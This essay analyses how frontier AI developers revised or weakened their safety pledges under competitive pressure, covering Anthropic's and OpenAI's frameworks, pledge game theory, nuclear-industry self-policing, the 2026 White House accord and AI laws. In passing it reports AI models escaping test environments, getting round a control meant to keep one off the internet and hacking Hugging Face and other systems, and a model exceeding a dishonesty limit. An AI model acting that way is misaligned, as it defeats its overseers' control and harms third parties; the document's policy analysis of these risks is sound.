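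Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI development. The strictest part of its promise was to stop until it had met this standard, which it had not yet defined. It promised to define ASL-4 before training or deploying any such model.

The earlier policy also allowed Anthropic to change its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones, so the promise was not quite unconditional. When the company replaced the policy in February 2026, it described the old version as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which overstates how rigid it had been. The exception helps in working out why Anthropic changed course, because if a rival's lapse had been the only reason, Anthropic could have used the exception and kept the promise.

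### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

For dangers that Anthropic already handles, its own commitments are close to what it recommends for the industry. It will keep its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want help with known chemical or biological weapons, and it expects to meet its industry recommendation in that area. It also expects to be able to argue convincingly that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

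For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

The gap between what Anthropic thinks developers should do and what it promises to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research, which it considers the most dangerous. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should be able to show that no government could steal it and that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports. It broadly expects to lead the industry but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

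The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), which took effect in July, includes an appendix on competitors that restores part of the old promise under certain conditions.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Having a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
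| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Making a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This means either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic ruled out counting a steady pace of progress, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Neither commitment to delay applies until Anthropic decides that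 a model has crossed the threshold.

The appendix leaves out a situation that seems quite likely, in which Anthropic has close competitors and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no commitment to delay, because its commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, much as in the assurance game.

Rivals may lead Anthropic to loosen its rules even if none of them is careless, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor. If it were 90% confident in each of four competitors, and their conduct were independent, it would be only 66% confident in all four. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, so a competitor that keeps its safety work secret can have the same effect as one that does none.

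OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed a rival's lapse, so they stay in place when it is unsure, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only once it has good evidence. But Anthropic's appendix can also raise standards, which OpenAI's clause cannot. For instance, OpenAI introduced monitoring in August 2026 that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If Anthropic judged this much better than its own monitoring and no more expensive for it to run, it would have to make a serious effort to catch up.

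The appendix does not prevent Anthropic from pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 and now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Around the start of September, it disclosed a training pause, which shows that it was willing to act on this statement, though the decision was entirely its own.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for its new policy when announcing it. One was that its tests were far less conclusive than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had added safeguards anyway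 as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence that left its own staff unsure was unlikely to persuade them.

Politics was another reason. Governments had begun to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, and Anthropic saw little progress toward federal regulation in the United States.

Finally, Anthropic said the safeguards it had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the promise's purpose.

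Anthropic put more weight on competitors in the policy itself. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The July version contains the same words.

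By its own account, Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do. It named no rival or breach in its explanation. It did not claim that competitors had kept all their promises, and xAI had broken at least one by then. But no careful company had yet paused alone and lost ground to careless ones.

### The case against the revision

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index wanted Anthropic to reverse the change, and Anthropic's own account partly supports them. It said the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. The promise had worked when it was tested, but Anthropic removed the requirement to stop just as it came to think it might not be able to meet the next level's standard, when the requirement would have made the most difference.

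Another objection is that the fear may be partly self-fulfilling. Axios described Anthropic as traditionally the more cautious of the two leading developers, at least in public. When such a company announces that it will not hold back alone, others have less reason to expect anyone to hold back. A rival that would have complied if it trusted Anthropic to do the same may now reconsider.

Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its competitors can also make the argument about setting the pace, and conclude that the world is better off if it stays ahead. OpenAI or Google could say this as sincerely as Anthropic, but they can't all be right.

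Anthropic's best defence is that the part of the promise it dropped had hardly any content, because nobody could have checked whether it met ASL-4 while ASL-4 was undefined. It also accepted new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must say when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models add much more risk. If it thinks the industry is creating a high risk and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to competitors' models, it must explain what it knows about those competitors and how this affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

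These duties should make it much harder for Anthropic to lower its standards quietly because of a competitor. But a reader who isn't convinced by the reasoning in such a report can no longer point to a rule that requires the company to stop.

### Breaches and revisions in order

Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access. All its models were still at ASL-2, and it narrowed the standard shortly before it first had to meet it. It said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have reached the same view a year earlier.

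In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion risks, a change that Goldman and Kahn reported in their headline. It said these risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through other policies.

| Date | Company | What happened | Part that rivals played in the company's public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI | Published only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline | None known |
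| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to define tests a level in advance | None |
| March–April 2025 | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety document (disputed) | None known |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Published its competitor clause and stopped tracking persuasion | The clause concerned what a rival might do |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed its ASL-3 security standard | None |
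| August 2025 | xAI | Released a model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty | None known |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards (disputed) | None known |
| February 2026 | Google | Updated Deep Think without publishing new evaluations (disputed) | None known |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause | It expected that others might not hold back |
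| June 2026 | xAI | Removed its limit on dishonesty | None known |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training, tightened monitoring and began rewriting its framework | None |
| By early September 2026 | Anthropic | Paused some training | None known |

A company can also weaken a promise without changing its text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Outsiders can't tell whether this case belongs in the table without knowing who now assesses these risks.

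### Three explanations

A company might loosen its rules because it saw a rival break a promise without consequences, or because it expected a rival to break one. Several companies might also loosen their rules because they all faced the same pressures, such as models approaching dangerous thresholds, inconclusive tests and a lack of regulation. These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions.

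| Explanation | When rules should loosen | Reasons companies should give | Who should go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a defector | Soon after a visible breach that seemed to pay | Others no longer follow the rule | The defector, then its closest competitors |
| Expecting defection | Possibly before any breach | What rivals might do | The company that would lose most by holding back alone |
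| Common pressures | As models approach thresholds, or as politics changes | Inconclusive tests, impractical safeguards, weak regulation | The companies with the most advanced models, perhaps together |

The stated reasons are the weakest of these tests, because a company that copied a defector would be unlikely to admit it.

### Little sign of copying

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the best candidate for copying a rival, but neither its timing nor its content fits well. It came in the same month as the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, both from close competitors. The revision took effect on 24 February, so Anthropic would have had at most about three weeks to react to GPT-5.3-Codex. It had almost certainly begun earlier, because it had to rewrite its whole policy, draw up a roadmap, write its first risk report and start trials of external review. The changes also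 differed from what OpenAI was accused of. OpenAI's critics said that it had neglected safeguards on its own staff's use of a model, whereas Anthropic removed a requirement to stop training and releasing models.

xAI's breach in August 2025 was clearer, and rivals had plenty of time to respond to it. No other developer is known to have released a model that failed a numerical limit in its own framework afterwards. The only company that changed its rules in an obviously related way was xAI, which removed the limit about ten months later. A company that rewrites a rule to fit what it has already done is not evidence of contagion.

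Developers copy one another and sometimes say so. OpenAI noted in footnotes to its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies later built filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. These examples all involve precautions spreading, which companies have more reason to acknowledge than copying a rival's bad idea.

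Competitor clauses may have spread in this way too. Anthropic's list of changes mentions no new exception for careless rivals in its March or May 2025 revisions, so Anthropic's exception probably dates from 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI published its clause. OpenAI had evidently studied Anthropic's policy by then. The problem is obvious, though, and both companies could easily have thought of the idea separately. If OpenAI did borrow it, then permission to respond to a breach spread before any breach had occurred.

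Companies may still have copied rivals without saying so. If a company shortened its tests after seeing a rival do so, the table would not show it, and the experiments on conditional cooperation suggest looking for small lapses of this kind. The record is therefore much better evidence about written rules than about how carefully staff follow them.

### Expectation and shared pressure

Both revisions that mentioned rivals addressed possible future situations. OpenAI wrote that another developer "might" release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic said the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic's old promise, if taken seriously, also left it with the most to lose if others raced ahead, so its bigger change is not surprising.

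Pressures shared by all the developers could explain the same events nearly as well. In April 2025 OpenAI said that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before applying it, and as it approached the next level, it gave up its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges. The four developers may have been following one another, or they may each have made promises about distant dangers and then loosened them as those dangers got closer.

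Expectation and common pressures are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Without competitors, Anthropic would still have had inconclusive tests and safeguards that it did not know how to build, but it could have waited for the science to improve without falling behind. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the models that would have tested it were then years away. The main change by 2026 was that keeping the promise might soon require sacrifices.

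I think the record favours a combination of these two explanations over copying. The main reservation is the small number of cases. Only two revisions, ten months apart, were clearly connected to rivals, and the main evidence of motive for both is what the company chose to publish.

### When OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not

August 2026 was close to a natural test of the fear behind Anthropic's revision. Anthropic said it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed its training pause. Axios pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

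OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold, though it could have treated Anthropic's position as a reason to hurry. It did not invoke its competitor clause, which would have applied only if Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI explained the pause by citing the attack on Hugging Face and the test results for Astra, without mentioning competitors.

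OpenAI also seems to have changed its mind about its framework because of its own experience. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later it was rewriting the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the accompanying changes in safety practice to the same two events. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke out. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

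The test was short and not very severe. Anthropic said it had strong safeguards, so OpenAI was not facing the careless competitor that Anthropic's policy describes. Within weeks, Anthropic had paused some training too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are safe.

OpenAI does not seem confident that developers can keep slowing down on their own. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action among the leading developers, together with government measures to change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Anthropic had reached much the same view in February and had already changed its promise because of it.

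Better evidence that developers loosen their rules because of rivals may appear in the companies' own documents. If OpenAI uses its clause, it will have to announce that and show that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because of what others have released, its risk report should describe the comparison. Either document would link a specific loosening of the rules to a competitor's conduct, which nothing published so far has done.

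## Audits, penalties and laws that could hold a pledge together

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote their rules so that their own obligations could change if a rival was careless. They would need such terms less if someone inspected every developer and punished those that broke their commitments. Experiments and the history of the American nuclear industry suggest that inspections and penalties can get people to keep a shared commitment. AI developers have some parts of such a system, but not the penalties.

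### Punishment in the laboratory

The steady decline in contributions that Fischbacher and Gächter observed can stop when people can punish free riders. Fehr and Gächter tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, using a similar game with groups of four and 20 tokens per person. Students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute, and ten in which they could also pay to reduce another member's earnings after seeing what everyone had given.

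In groups that stayed together, students contributed about 38% of their tokens without punishment and about 85% with it. In groups that changed every round, the figures were about 19% and 58%. Students in the changing groups had little to gain from reforming a free rider they would probably not meet again, but many paid to punish anyway.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group without sanctions and one whose members could punish and reward each other. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly zero.

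AI developers might not drift towards an enforceable pledge, even once they saw that it worked. In the experiment, each group kept the benefits of its own contributions, but a company that stays out of a safety pledge still benefits if the signatories prevent a disaster, so it has much less reason to join.

Review seems to achieve less when it carries no penalties. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups set a common target, then had members pledge amounts before deciding what to contribute. Letting members review one another raised their pledges more than their contributions. The Seoul pledge used much the same method, since companies had to publish their plans but faced no penalty for falling short.

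### How nuclear operators police each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had realised that another accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who can recognize a badly run plant and are hard to fool. INPO then grades the plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. The public doesn't see the reports, which makes staff more willing to talk openly about mistakes.

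A poor grade also raises an operator's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when setting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can fine an operator or shut its plant, backs up both the grades and the premiums.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO recognised the problems with the plant's management earlier than most and criticised it for years without much effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner took the problems far more seriously once the plant was closed. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leadership was to blame, and the chief executive and president soon left.

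An AI version would need inspectors with similar access, an insurer or investor who charged more after a bad result, and a regulator able to stop a release. Developers are beginning to face some financial pressure. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus. But no American agency licenses AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

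Competition would also make copying INPO difficult. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, often as regulated monopolies, so they could show a visiting engineer their weaknesses without losing customers. An AI developer that opened its research clusters to a rival's engineers would reveal its most valuable secrets.

### The White House accord of September 2026

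On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

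Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though both had signed the White House and Seoul pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. No Chinese developer signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated the draft, so a company the accord is meant to restrain largely wrote it.

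The accord asks each company to control what its models can do and prevent them from breaking into other systems. It also asks for an internal team to make sure these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee both and see that problems are fixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording on hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

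The text set no penalties or dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | Problem it could reduce | Date agreed in December | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Weak or missing precautions | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Each company sets its own standards |
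| Internal team | Staff neglecting rules or reading them more and more loosely | Formed by 31 December 2026 | The team works for the company it checks |
| External auditor | Breaches that outsiders cannot see | Hired by 31 December 2026 | No date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Warnings that never reach the top | Meeting planned by 31 January 2027 | The committee may decide to accept the risk |

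The last date is less binding than the others, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by then.

Much of the first layer is not new. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the recommended practices. The leading developers had controls against hacking, for instance, but the model that attacked Hugging Face got around a control meant to keep it off the internet. Promising to have such controls therefore adds little, though checking whether they work could help a good deal.

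The internal team would report directly to an independent board committee, which would make it harder for managers to bury employees' warnings. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns months before the attack and that the company ignored them. The team might also slow norm decay inside a company, because somebody's job would depend on noticing when a six-week test had been cut to four weeks.

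The auditor matters most for a pledge among rivals because it could discover shortened tests and poor security around model weights. But accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the audits or show them to the other signatories. If only the company's own board sees a bad result, its rivals have no more reason than before to trust the company.

The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". That doesn't clearly include judging whether the company has set its danger thresholds sensibly or was right to say that a model hadn't crossed one. An outsider would be most useful for this kind of judgment. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created great pressure to declare models incapable of dangerous things, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

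Who pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

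No layer punishes a company that fails its audit, and none says what the other five should do about it.

### For and against leaving it to the companies

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing advanced AI remain unanswered.

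The best argument for self-regulation is that only AI developers know enough to write the rules. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best safety measures and that technologists should take the lead. A law specifying the right tests for the models of 2023 would have been badly out of date by 2026. Companies can also agree within days. The accord grew out of a conversation at a state dinner the week before, whereas Congress had spent years failing to pass a law.

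The accord may also become a step towards legislation, since its signatories acknowledged that making the measures law might eventually make sense. A legislature could learn from a year of audits which requirements work.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of the oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it, as INPO had. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues that developers have backslid on their commitments over the past year, and so should contribute expertise to the rules but not write them.

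In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to define how to measure safety, tell the relevant outsiders about failures and make the company fix them.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Ball's argument concerns who should write technical standards, while the critics mostly worry about who checks and enforces them. A law could let engineers write the standards and still punish a company that ignored them. Responsible Care, which also relied on the companies' own expertise, is a reason to doubt that expertise is enough without enforcement.

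### How a law changes the companies' choices

In the five-company example, a company gains 2 by breaking the promise in any single period. If a law penalized any company in breach by an average of more than 2 per period, all five would comply even if they expected their rivals not to, so seeing one company defect would not lead the others to follow.

A penalty too small to achieve this can still sustain a pledge. Suppose breaking the promise costs a company 1 per period on average, and the regulator continues to fine companies after the pledge collapses. A company that breaks its promise while the other four comply earns 3 once, then loses 1 in every later period. Complying is worthwhile if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3 − δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is at least 1/4.

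| Companies complying | δ needed without a penalty | δ needed with an average penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Complying never pays | 0.50 |

The penalty makes the biggest difference after somebody has defected. Without it, two defectors end the pledge however patient the other three companies are, but with it those three can keep the pledge going if δ is at least 1/2. A modest law could therefore stop a breach from spreading even if it failed to prevent that breach.

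This depends on a regulator that would fine the entire industry if every company stopped complying. A regulator might find that harder than fining one offender, especially if it thought the companies were essential to national security.

A law also binds companies that never signed a pledge. In the assurance game, a company will comply if it is confident that all the others will. A credible law may work mainly by providing that confidence, in which case the regulator might rarely have to fine anyone.

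### Penalties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Only the state's attorney general can seek its civil penalties, and Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation.

In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes. If breaking a rule let a company release an important model even a day earlier, a fine of that size would be negligible, particularly since the company might not be caught. Fines for several violations could add up, and an official finding that a company had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine. Still, the penalties under SB 53 fall well short of the average penalty in the example, which was a third of the cost of complying.

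Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to make it more like California's law. The act was due to take effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

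Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in one quarter that spring, and 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $800 million. A fine that large could plausibly outweigh the benefit of skipping a precaution.

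No fine under any of these laws was publicly known by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would be the first serious test of the Commission's new powers, though some lawyers think an exemption for research covers this kind of testing.

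Private lawsuits could also impose penalties. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a computer fraud law and argue that it cannot excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. If courts agree, damages could deter carelessness even where no regulator acts. But such a lawsuit needs a victim, so it would rarely punish a company that skipped a test but harmed no one.

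The American laws may not last. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A company deciding whether to invest in compliance has to consider that the laws could disappear, along with its rivals' reason to comply.

### Separate documents for the law

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking the rules in its framework but lets the company write most of those rules. The law can strengthen a company's reasons to keep its promises, but it can also give the company a reason to promise less, because specific promises create much more legal risk than vague ones.

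Anthropic had supported SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as the required document. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner because it sorts risks into tiers without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards for each one. The detailed promises stayed in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is voluntary.

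Anthropic said in December 2025 that its compliance framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulations, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. The distinction is reasonable, because a company might never promise an ambitious safeguard if it could be fined when the safeguard turned out to be unworkable. But it also meant that two months later Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the document that the law enforces.

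OpenAI has made a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. That document is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI continues to use the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further.

For biological and chemical risk, the second and third of the three tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*. Unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, however, the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not require a halt in development at its third tier. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and leaves OpenAI to decide what is acceptable.

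The *Frontier Governance Framework* also states that OpenAI "may" consult external experts, including independent evaluators, but doesn't require it to. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on a list of safeguards in the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no comparable list for its cybersecurity tiers, so critics would find it harder to show that the same conduct broke a legally enforceable promise.

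Legal requirements have also made the companies' promises broader in some respects and harder to change in secret, though the most demanding promises remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its voluntary framework in 2025. It also has tiers for loss of control over a model, some of which OpenAI still calls exploratory. OpenAI must review the document every year and publish significant changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

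Larger fines would not solve this problem and might make it worse by giving companies even more reason to be vague. Auditing would not be enough either. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Somebody other than the company has to set the minimum a framework must contain. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the standards, and companies cannot write the rules for their own audits.

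### Promises that start only when enough rivals join

A company afraid of holding back alone could promise to hold back only if enough competitors made the same promise. Treaties often include such a condition. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer could take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it.

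In the five-company example, suppose a pledge binds nobody until all five have signed. If any company refuses, they all earn 0. If they all sign and comply, each earns 2. Signing is therefore safe, and no company can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. If the pledge needs only four signatures, the four earn 1 each and the fifth earns 4, so each company would prefer to be the one that stays out.

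If every developer must sign, a single company can block the pledge. That company might be reckless, or might believe it is about to win the race. New developers make the problem worse, since a pledge that included every serious competitor in 2024 might not in 2026. According to Rubio-Licht, Musk has called for American companies to let each other, and three or four leading Chinese developers, test their models before release. An agreement that depended on all of them would be very hard to start, but excluding the Chinese developers would give every American signatory an excuse to leave later.

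The condition also solves only the problem of joining, because each company is again tempted to break the pledge once it is in force. The companies could agree that any breach ends the pledge, which would make the threat to stop complying more credible. But then a single breach, or even a mistaken accusation, would end the whole agreement. A temporary suspension would be less dangerous and would give the companies time to find out what had happened.

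Under either version, each company needs evidence it trusts about the others' conduct. Anthropic's appendix on competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so it could easily remain unused. Amodei has proposed that companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that they keep their safety commitments. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators working inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were complying without revealing how their models work.

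### A common standards body

The chief executives of three competing developers have come fairly close to agreeing on who might test advanced AI. In July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating it. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three supported independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. Rubio-Licht reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

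Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the SEC supervises it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that an AI body could likewise pay for expert testers without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year, while the government decided which standards became binding.

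A body like this could provide the penalty that the White House and Seoul pledges lacked. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that self-regulatory organisations can investigate members, fine them and exclude them from the market. A stockbroker can hardly operate outside FINRA, so expulsion may put it out of business. If developers needed the new body's approval to sell their most capable models, losing that approval would hurt them far more than losing the good reputation that comes from signing a pledge.

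A penalty as large as expulsion is difficult to use. The Cato Institute describes a case in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer that kept selling its models during a similar review might replace the disputed model before the review ended. An AI body would probably also need smaller penalties that it could impose quickly, such as delaying a single release.

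Critics also worry about who would control a body funded by the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and that a former FINRA head of enforcement considers its fines too low. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, each would pay a large share of the budget, and the testers might hesitate to fail a model from their biggest funder.

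Lawfare proposes a government supervisor that would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, punish companies if the body did not, and sanction the body if necessary. No existing agency fits the role well. The SEC has the most experience supervising such organisations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A new agency could hire the right people, but Congress might take years to create it.

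If the testing body is voluntary, membership is a problem. Lawfare notes that every major American developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which could provide a starting point. But xAI also has the clearest breach on record. If it declined to join, the body could test everyone else's models thoroughly and still leave its members unsure whether they could wait for the results without losing ground to xAI.

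### What antitrust law allows

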